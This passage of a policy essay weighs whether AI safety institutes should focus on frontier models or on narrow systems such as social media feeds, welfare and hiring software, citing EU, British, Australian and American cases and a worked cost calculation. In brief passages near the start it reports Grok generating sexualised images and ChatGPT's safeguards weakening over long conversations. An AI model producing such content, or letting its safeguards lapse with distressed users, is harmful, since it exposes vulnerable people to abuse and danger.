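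Two months later, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations in a given week that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of its more than 800 million weekly users. The figure doesn't show how many of them the chatbot harmed. Most may have been in distress already, and some may have got useful support. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But the participants chose how long to spend on it, so loneliness could have led to heavy use, as it could among teenagers on social media.

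The sexualised images that Dodds complained about in parliament are easier to attribute, because Grok itself produced them.

An institute that already has pre-release access to models could test for some of these harms. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so evaluators could pose as a distressed teenager over several hundred messages and record when the chatbot stops suggesting that he talk to someone.

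## Whether other regulators already cover narrow AI

People who would put frontier models first assume that other public bodies already oversee recommendation feeds, hiring software and hospital alarms. European and British law now broadly provides for oversight of the largest feeds, though the practical results are much weaker. Often, no public body oversees the programs that judge benefit claimants and job applicants.

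### What European law asks of a feed

The Digital Services Act makes most online platforms explain, in their terms and conditions, the main factors their recommender systems use. Platforms above the act's size threshold must also:

- offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user
- assess every year how the recommender's design could add to serious risks, including risks to children and to mental health
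- take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks
- pay for a yearly independent audit
- give the European Commission data, and an explanation of the algorithm, when it asks

The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The act doesn't tell a company what to promote. A platform may rank posts by how many comments it expects them to attract, if it has assessed and addressed the risks. Much therefore depends on the company's own assessment, and Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found large gaps in TikTok's. TikTok accepted that watching similar videos repeatedly can harm people even when every video follows its rules. But it gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that combined this risk with extended use and social comparison, and it published little about what its feed shows users after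 they watch a first sad video.

TikTok's main safeguard is a model that spaces out similar videos. The company argued that the remaining risk was only medium, citing the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. The safeguard deals with videos that break no rules, so, as Isola pointed out, the removals can't show whether it works.

### The TikTok case

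The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Almost two years later, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission objected to the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time reminders. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

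The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess a risk properly or to take effective measures against it, but doesn't have to prove that the algorithm made anyone depressed. A regulator that had to prove that ranking itself causes harm would have to wait years for the experiments.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. TikTok can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides. The size of the possible fine depends on whether it is based on the turnover of TikTok or of its parent company, ByteDance. Negreiro and Anaç put TikTok's turnover at more than €30 billion, which would allow a fine of six per cent, or about €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker used ByteDance's turnover,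 which the company reportedly hoped would reach up to $186 billion in 2025, making the possible fine about $11 billion.

The case has since grown to include preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July and on the "For You" feed in November. The November notice, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, is the most direct challenge to a ranking algorithm so far. It concerns how the feed recommends more of the same when a user shows interest in sadness, isolation or body image. The finding is still preliminary, and TikTok has not paid a fine or been ordered to change its feed.

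### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, power over feeds as well as illegal content. Since July 2025, platforms that children use have had to protect them from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Under Ofcom's codes, riskier platforms should filter this content out of children's recommendations. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can make it demonstrate its algorithm while officials watch remotely. Ofcom issued its first fines in late 2025 to smaller targets, such as the message board 4chan and the operators of pornography and "nudify" sites, and none of the fines concerned how content is ranked.

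The codes mainly cover the content a child sees. They contain much less about feeds that keep a 14-year-old watching harmless videos until two in the morning, although the government's decision to bar under-16s from social media would be a blunter way to address that.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Platforms closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. The law covers who can hold an account but does not regulate how platforms rank content. A 15-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in, and at 16 she can open an account and use the same feeds.

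The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, also publishes expectations about the safe design of recommender systems. The commissioner can make companies report on whether they meet these expectations, but can't fine a company merely for falling short.

### What American courts decided

No American federal agency has general powers over how feeds rank posts. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act also protects companies from liability for what their users publish. Families and states have therefore sued social media companies over the design of their apps.

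On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, known as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the jurors had to decide whether compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her mental health problems and whether defective design had directly caused her distress. They did not have to decide whether the companies had created those problems. The companies pointed to abuse at home and to her therapist's records, which never listed social media as a factor.

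The verdict shows that a jury will treat an app as a defective product. The lawyers attacked several features together, so it's unclear what the jurors thought of the ranking algorithm itself. The verdict didn't order changes to any of the features. The case was a test for about 2,000 others. A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

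The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children and ordered the company to pay $375 million. The jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the design question. In August he found that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations had contributed to depression, self-harm and suicide risk among young people. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). He also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month and required warnings.

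But the judge left autoplay, infinite scroll and content recommendation unchanged. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that he did so because the whole industry uses these features, and restricting them on Meta's apps alone would put the company at a disadvantage. The blogger rawveg, in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, quotes a sentence of the order that denies any relief on "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms".

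The one exception is that Biedscheid barred Meta from recommending a child's account to an adult who has no connection with the child. This changes a recommender system to address one of the most severe harms, contact from predators. The ban applies only in New Mexico and has no deadline, and Meta plans to appeal.

The two New Mexico awards total $942 million. Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), so it earns that much in less than six days. In October, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty. Hendricks reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* (2026) that this was a separate case about misleading statements on privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and that an appeal could take three or four years.

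The agreement that comes closest to covering an ordinary feed is Meta's August settlement with most American states, in which it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta must let teenagers switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised, but doesn't have to remove infinite scroll. About $5 billion of the money, and some of the stricter limits, depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, but its recommendations will not bind the company, and the public is unlikely to see its reports.

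In Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta’s New Product Manager* (2026), Mike Masnick objects to the whole approach, arguing that judges don't understand the trade-offs in designing an app, that the evidence of harm is thin, and that another judge could read the same studies and rule the other way. The last point is hard to answer, because a court has to choose its remedies even though the evidence on individual features is uncertain. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features harm children most, and that the evidence for each one will look weaker when researchers test it alone, because the features work in combination.

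### Welfare, hiring and hospitals

Feeds at least have regulators and well-funded opponents. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government's own software harms people and no outside body can stop it. From 2015, the welfare agency compared the income people reported each fortnight with an average from their annual tax records. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and received benefits in the second half, the program counted this as A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights and demanded that she repay benefits she had been entitled to.

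Through its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people before conceding in court in November 2019 that the debts were unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had investigated in 2017 but could only recommend changes. In 2023, a royal commission proposed giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Robodebt used simple arithmetic and hardly counts as AI, but a machine-learning system that made the same mistake would have been subject to the same weak oversight.

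Dutch law was stronger, and in 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for using a risk model that treated applicants' nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefits. By then, demands to repay money had already ruined thousands of families.

New York City has one of the few laws that specifically regulate hiring software. Since July 2023, employers have had to get a yearly independent bias audit before using certain automated tools, and to publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit summary. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers can decide for themselves that a tool has too little influence on their decisions to be covered.

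Enforcement was weak as well. The city department responsible received two complaints in two years, which isn't surprising, since a rejected applicant seldom knows that software was involved. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. When the state comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies, they found at least 17.

Ordinary discrimination law covers hiring software too, but it is slow. Derek Mobley filed suit in February 2023, after more than 100 job rejections, against Workday, whose software many large employers use. A judge did not let other applicants over 40 join his age discrimination claim until May 2025.

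Regulators already cover some hospital software. The American FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. However, a 2016 law exempts software that only advises doctors and lets them check the basis for its advice, and Epic's sepsis alarm spread through hospitals without FDA authorisation. The FDA said in 2022 that programs predicting urgent conditions such as sepsis should count as devices, and in 2024 it authorised the first AI tool for sepsis, made by Prenosis. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on some advisory software. Whether the FDA can regulate a scoring program therefore depends on how doctors are meant to use the score.

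### Staff, money and access

Online safety regulators are not poor by the standards of AI safety institutes. These are approximate figures:

| Body | Yearly funding | Staff | How it gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, online safety work | £90m | Several hundred | Can demand data and demonstrations |
| European Commission, Digital Services Act team | €45m in fees from platforms in the first year | 120 in early 2025, with 200 planned | Can demand data and inspect algorithms |
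| Australia's eSafety Commissioner | A$42m | – | Can demand reports |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £66m | More than 100 technical staff | Companies' cooperation |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | A$7.5m | – | Companies' cooperation |

Australia's online safety regulator has more than five times the budget of the country's AI institute. The gap between Ofcom and the AI Security Institute in Britain is smaller than it looks, because Ofcom's online rules apply to more than 100,000 services, while the institute deals mainly with a handful of developers. Most of those services are tiny, but Ofcom also has to cover terrorism, fraud and child abuse material, and only some of its staff work on ranking.

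A regulator's legal powers matter more than its budget, because they let it compel a company to explain how its feed works. AI safety institutes have the advantage of staff who test AI full time. The European Commission has tried to combine legal powers with specialist staff through its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville. The bodies that oversee welfare and hiring generally have neither specialist testers nor strong rights of access.

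### How long the cases took

| Case | Began | Result so far | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards, EU | April 2024 | Binding promise to withdraw them, August 2024 | 105 days |
| X, EU | December 2023 | €120m fine, December 2025 | Nearly 2 years |
| TikTok's design and feed, EU | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, February to November 2026 | Unfinished after more than 2½ years |
| New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta | December 2023 | Verdict in March 2026, judge's order in August | 2 years 8 months |
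| American states against Meta | 2023 | Settlement, August 2026 | Nearly 3 years |

The quickest case under the EU's Digital Services Act involved a TikTok app that rewarded people with points for watching videos. TikTok had launched the rewards in only two EU countries and had little to lose by dropping them. The "For You" feed is its main product, so it has more reason to fight changes to it. The first fine under the Act was against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers. The Commission continued to investigate X's recommender system.

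These delays weaken the claim that other regulators regulate feeds effectively. A child who was 13 when the Commission opened the TikTok case is now 15 or 16. But the delays don't show that an AI safety institute would be faster. An institute could finish a study in months, but a regulator would still have to hear the company's defence before ordering a change.

### Does nobody cover frontier models?

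The frontier-first view also relies on the claim that general-purpose models have no regulator of their own. This was a fair description of most countries in 2023, but it is now wrong about the European Union and only partly right about the United States.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can test a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The main weakness is that these duties apply to models on the European market, so a developer may be able to avoid them by keeping a powerful model for purely internal use.

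Three American states have passed narrower laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares them, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits.

| State | In force | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
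| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws make developers disclose what they are doing, and the Illinois audits will check some of it. The laws are much weaker than a power to test a model and keep it off the market. Britain and Australia have no comparable law in force, though Australia has proposed one.

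The possible fines are also larger for feeds than for general-purpose models. Meta, which runs feeds and builds such models, had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). For its feeds, it could be fined up to about $20 billion under Britain's online safety law and $12 billion under the Digital Services Act. For its models, it could be fined up to about $6 billion under the AI Act and $1 million for a first violation of New York's frontier law. On paper, large feeds are more heavily regulated than general-purpose models, though maximum fines are a poor guide to what a regulator will do.

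### Law, money or skill

A safety institute can give another public body technical skill but not legal powers, and it has little money to spare. How much it could help therefore depends on what the other body lacks.

In Britain and Australia, the gap for frontier models is mostly legal. Britain has some of the best evaluators in the world, but they can't stop a release. The EU, by contrast, has new powers to test models but needs people who can use them well.

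Europe and Britain have strong laws covering large feeds, and their regulators have reasonable budgets but could use better measurements. An institute's staff could set up test accounts, linger on videos about loneliness, and count how many of the next hundred videos are similar. They could then show interest in something else and measure how long the similar videos keep appearing. Isola found no figures of this kind in TikTok's report. Australia's eSafety Commissioner could use such figures too, although the country would need a new law before anyone could order a platform to change its ranking.

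In New Mexico, the judge accepted that recommendations had harmed children but held back because Meta's competitors used them too. Better measurements would therefore have made little difference, and only an industry-wide rule can remove the judge's objection.

Oversight of AI in hiring needs more than one remedy. New York City's inspectors missed violations that other auditors found, so training would help, but even well-trained inspectors can't do much about a law that lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

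An institute's expertise would add least in welfare, unless it came with new legal powers. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before Robodebt began, that its method of averaging people's income was probably unlawful. An evaluator who found the same fault in 2017 could only have made recommendations, as the ombudsman did.

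## What a government gives up by choosing one over the other

Frontier work takes up an institute's staff time, and many critics think that talk of future catastrophe also draws the attention of the public and ministers away from present harm. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's reply.

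### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

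People who read about extinction became more convinced that AI could cause it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently become less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses, which participants generally thought more likely than extinction.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and testing that many will produce some effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

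The LessWrong essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concluded from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measured what people thought after reading five headlines, not after years of news coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks, as a finance ministry must when it decides how to spend limited money. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said public debate shouldn't be "either-or". That is reasonable advice for public debate, but it is hard for a government to follow when it sets a budget.

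Voters' worries are also a poor guide to what ministers do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings about extinction had not mobilised the public in a lasting way, and that people respond more to nearer harms such as job losses. Yet those warnings did reach governments, and three of the four round tables on risk at the Bletchley summit dealt with misuse, sudden advances or loss of control.

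Evidence about money and policy from the same year is mixed, but it doesn't show that present harms lost funding or attention. President Biden's order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as the largest training runs. In August 2023, three months after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. That was more than twice its 2021 grant. But a charity's grants are weak evidence of how a government institute will use its staff, and Britain's experience is a better test of that.

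### What the British institute dropped

When Rishi Sunak set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images.

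Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the institute may have given up little existing research on bias, but it is no longer expected to do more.

Ten days later, Kyle wrote to a parliamentary committee that the technology department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which involves checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly. He mentioned no new money or staff in the letter. The challenge is a grant competition that the government opened in 2023, before the institute dropped the subject, with up to £400,000 for new ways of reducing bias. It funds people to develop remedies, so it hardly replaces a team that could test a hiring program. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had said on the day of the renaming that it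 was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms.

Some people who worry about frontier models also disliked the change. The American Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that the new focus was on harms with a human culprit and neglected systems that fail by themselves. It compared this to worrying about a plane's pilot but ignoring the plane. Kyle's letter did mention risks from the models themselves, however, and the institute has kept testing for them. Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, feared that officials would use the language of security to justify approving models for military use after superficial checks.

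The AI Security Institute still studies some everyday harms. *Navigating the uncharted* describes an institute team that works on emotional dependence on AI companions, fraud, instability in financial markets, and overreliance on AI in critical services such as energy grids. The team gives priority to risks that current and near-term frontier AI makes possible, so it can study a teenager's attachment to a chatbot, but the effects of a video recommender on that teenager fall outside its priorities.

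The renaming is weaker evidence of distraction than it first appears, because the government dropped a kind of harm rather than a kind of system. The institute's work no longer covered bias, whether in the newest chatbot or in a simple scoring program. The change made little difference to work on recommender systems, which the institute had never made a priority.

### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

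The European Union comes closer to what the critics describe. Its AI Act classes software used to assess job applicants, borrowers or benefit claimants as high-risk, and requires its makers to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

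Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) replied that industry representatives were mainly responsible for the late standards, so it was especially regrettable that companies were using the lateness to argue for delay.

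In July 2025 business leaders from firms including Airbus, BNP Paribas and Philips asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and those for general-purpose models (Pinsent Masons, *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). More than 50 civil society groups opposed any pause (Kroet, *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*, 2025). The companies got a delay only for the high-risk duties. They were still urging lawmakers in March 2026 to adopt it swiftly (DigitalEurope, *Omnibus joint industry letter*, 2026).

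The most likely explanation for the different outcomes is administrative. For general-purpose models, the Commission needed one code of practice, which its appointed experts wrote, and one enforcer, its own AI Office. The high-risk rules needed a whole set of technical standards and a working authority in each of 27 countries. If the AI Office had abandoned its work on frontier models, Germany and Portugal would not have appointed their authorities any sooner. The only high-risk work that frontier work might have delayed is the Commission's own guidance, which was also late. Officials may have been too busy with the code to write it on time, but nobody has shown that they were.

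The delay was also part of a wider campaign to cut regulation. The Commission has proposed ten packages of cuts since February 2025, in fields including agriculture and defence, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Lawmakers were still concerned with present harm, and in the same regulation they banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

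### Colorado's law and the American retreat

In 2024 Colorado passed the first American law to put broad duties on companies that make or use high-risk AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The legislature delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect.

The replacement removed all three of those duties, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group. From January 2027, companies will have to tell people when software has played a part in an important decision about them. People who are turned down will be able to correct wrong information and, in some cases, ask for a person to reconsider. Many industries are exempt.

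Almost as soon as Colorado's governor signed the state's 2024 AI law, he, its sponsor and the attorney general promised to change it, citing concerns from the technology industry, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, blamed the law's demise on "massive amounts of money" and the Trump administration's change of direction, according to the Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*.

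Other states have also retreated. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) described a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination that year, while Democratic states slowly advanced frontier rules. The frontier rules do not seem to have caused the collapse, because the states that passed them did not retreat furthest on automated decisions.

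| Place | Automated or high-risk decisions | Frontier or general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties in force |
| Colorado | Replaced by a weaker law before taking effect | No law like California's |
| California | New rules from its privacy regulator | Law in force since January 2026 |
| New York | Broad bill passed the state Senate in 2026 | Law in force from January 2027 |
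| Connecticut | New rules on hiring software | Whistleblower protection, in the same 2026 law |

Connecticut's law, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, is the clearest example of legislators addressing frontier models and narrow AI together. With only a handful of states to compare, we can't rule out that frontier bills sometimes took up time that a discrimination bill needed. But Colorado, which retreated most sharply from regulating discrimination, had no frontier law competing for legislators' attention.

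Frontier bills also faced industry pressure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) reports that California's governor vetoed the first major one in 2024 and that the laws California and New York later passed were narrower. OpenAI had opposed earlier bills but endorsed the one in Illinois, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a start-up lobby group. One reason may be that frontier laws apply to a few very large developers and mostly require documents and reports. Colorado's original law would have affected employers, lenders and landlords throughout the state, so it had many more opponents.

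Laws aimed at one industry's use of narrow AI have done better. By July 2026, Brennen had counted at least six new state laws restricting how health insurers use AI. A legislator who wants to protect people from scoring software may have more success regulating one industry at a time, whatever happens to frontier rules.

### A sum with invented numbers

Even if warnings about catastrophe don't distract anyone, an institute's money still runs out. One way to compare two projects is to estimate what the next $1 million would achieve in each:

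Value = expected yearly harm × share of it that the money averts × chance that nobody else would have done the work

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a narrow system is certain to do $1 billion of harm a year, the extra money would avert 0.1% of it, and there is an 80% chance that a regulator or university would do the work anyway:

$1 billion × 0.001 × 0.2 = $0.2 million

Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a frontier model causes $100 billion of harm. The money would again avert 0.1%, but there is only a 20% chance that somebody else would do the work:

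0.01 × $100 billion × 0.001 × 0.8 = $0.8 million

The expected harm is $1 billion a year in both cases, so the frontier project ranks higher only because fewer others would take it on. Neither project averts as much harm in a year as it costs. A minister could use this calculation to rank the projects, but would need better numbers, or benefits that last several years, to justify paying for either.

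The next table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the two projects were worth the same.

| Input | Starting value | Value at which the projects tie |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | 1% | 0.25% |
| Size of the catastrophe | $100 billion | $25 billion |
| Share of the catastrophe averted | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| Chance that others act on the catastrophe | 20% | 80% |
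| Size of the present harm | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Share of the present harm averted | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Chance that others act on the present harm | 80% | 20% |

A fourfold change in any of the multiplied factors produces a tie, so in practice the ranking depends on the factors people disagree about by much more than that. The most obvious is the yearly chance of catastrophe. Published estimates for the years to 2030 run from well under 1% to more than 20%, partly because forecasters define a catastrophe differently. The share of harm averted may be just as uncertain. Nobody has measured how much harm a year of testing prevents, and an institute that can't stop a release may prevent very little.

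The chance that others will act is easier to investigate, and it varies by country. Where no outside body checks benefits software, that chance might be 10% instead of 80%, and the narrow project would be worth $0.9 million. A small country might also conclude that Britain and the developers were 95% likely to run the frontier tests it had in mind, which would make its own frontier project worth only $0.05 million. Britain and Australia could therefore be right to choose differently even if they agreed about every harm.

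The formula treats every dollar of harm alike, so a billion dollars lost by insured companies counts the same as a billion taken from people on benefits, who may lose their homes as a result. Officials who care about that difference would have to give the second loss more weight, and the formula provides no way to work out how much.

Some losses are also permanent. A government can refund an unlawful debt, but it can't give back the years of distress. Nobody can reverse the deaths from an engineered pandemic, and if humanity died out, no one would be left to learn from the mistake. This is a reason to count an irreversible catastrophe for more than its expected cost in dollars, but it doesn't apply to every frontier risk, because people can repair the damage from most cyberattacks.

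Diminishing returns are a reason to fund both. Suppose each further $1 million spent on the same problem averts half as much harm as the million before it. The first million of frontier work is worth $0.8 million, the second $0.4 million and the third $0.2 million, the same as the first million spent on the narrow system. An institute with $4 million would then do best to spend three on frontier work and one on the narrow system, so someone who accepts every number in the frontier-first case could still want a quarter of the budget to go elsewhere.

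Doubt about the inputs is harder to handle. Suppose an official thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%. The average is about 1%, which again makes the frontier project worth $0.8 million. But the project is worth either $8,000 or $1.6 million, and the high estimate accounts for nearly all of the average. Persuading the official to give some weight to an even higher estimate can therefore move frontier work further up the list, whether or not that estimate is well supported.

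The same uncertainty makes some research worth more than the harm it directly prevents. If a test could show which of the two probabilities was right, the official would keep the money on frontier work if the risk was high and move it to the narrow system if it was low. Each $1 million would then be worth $0.9 million on average instead of $0.8 million, before subtracting the cost of the test.
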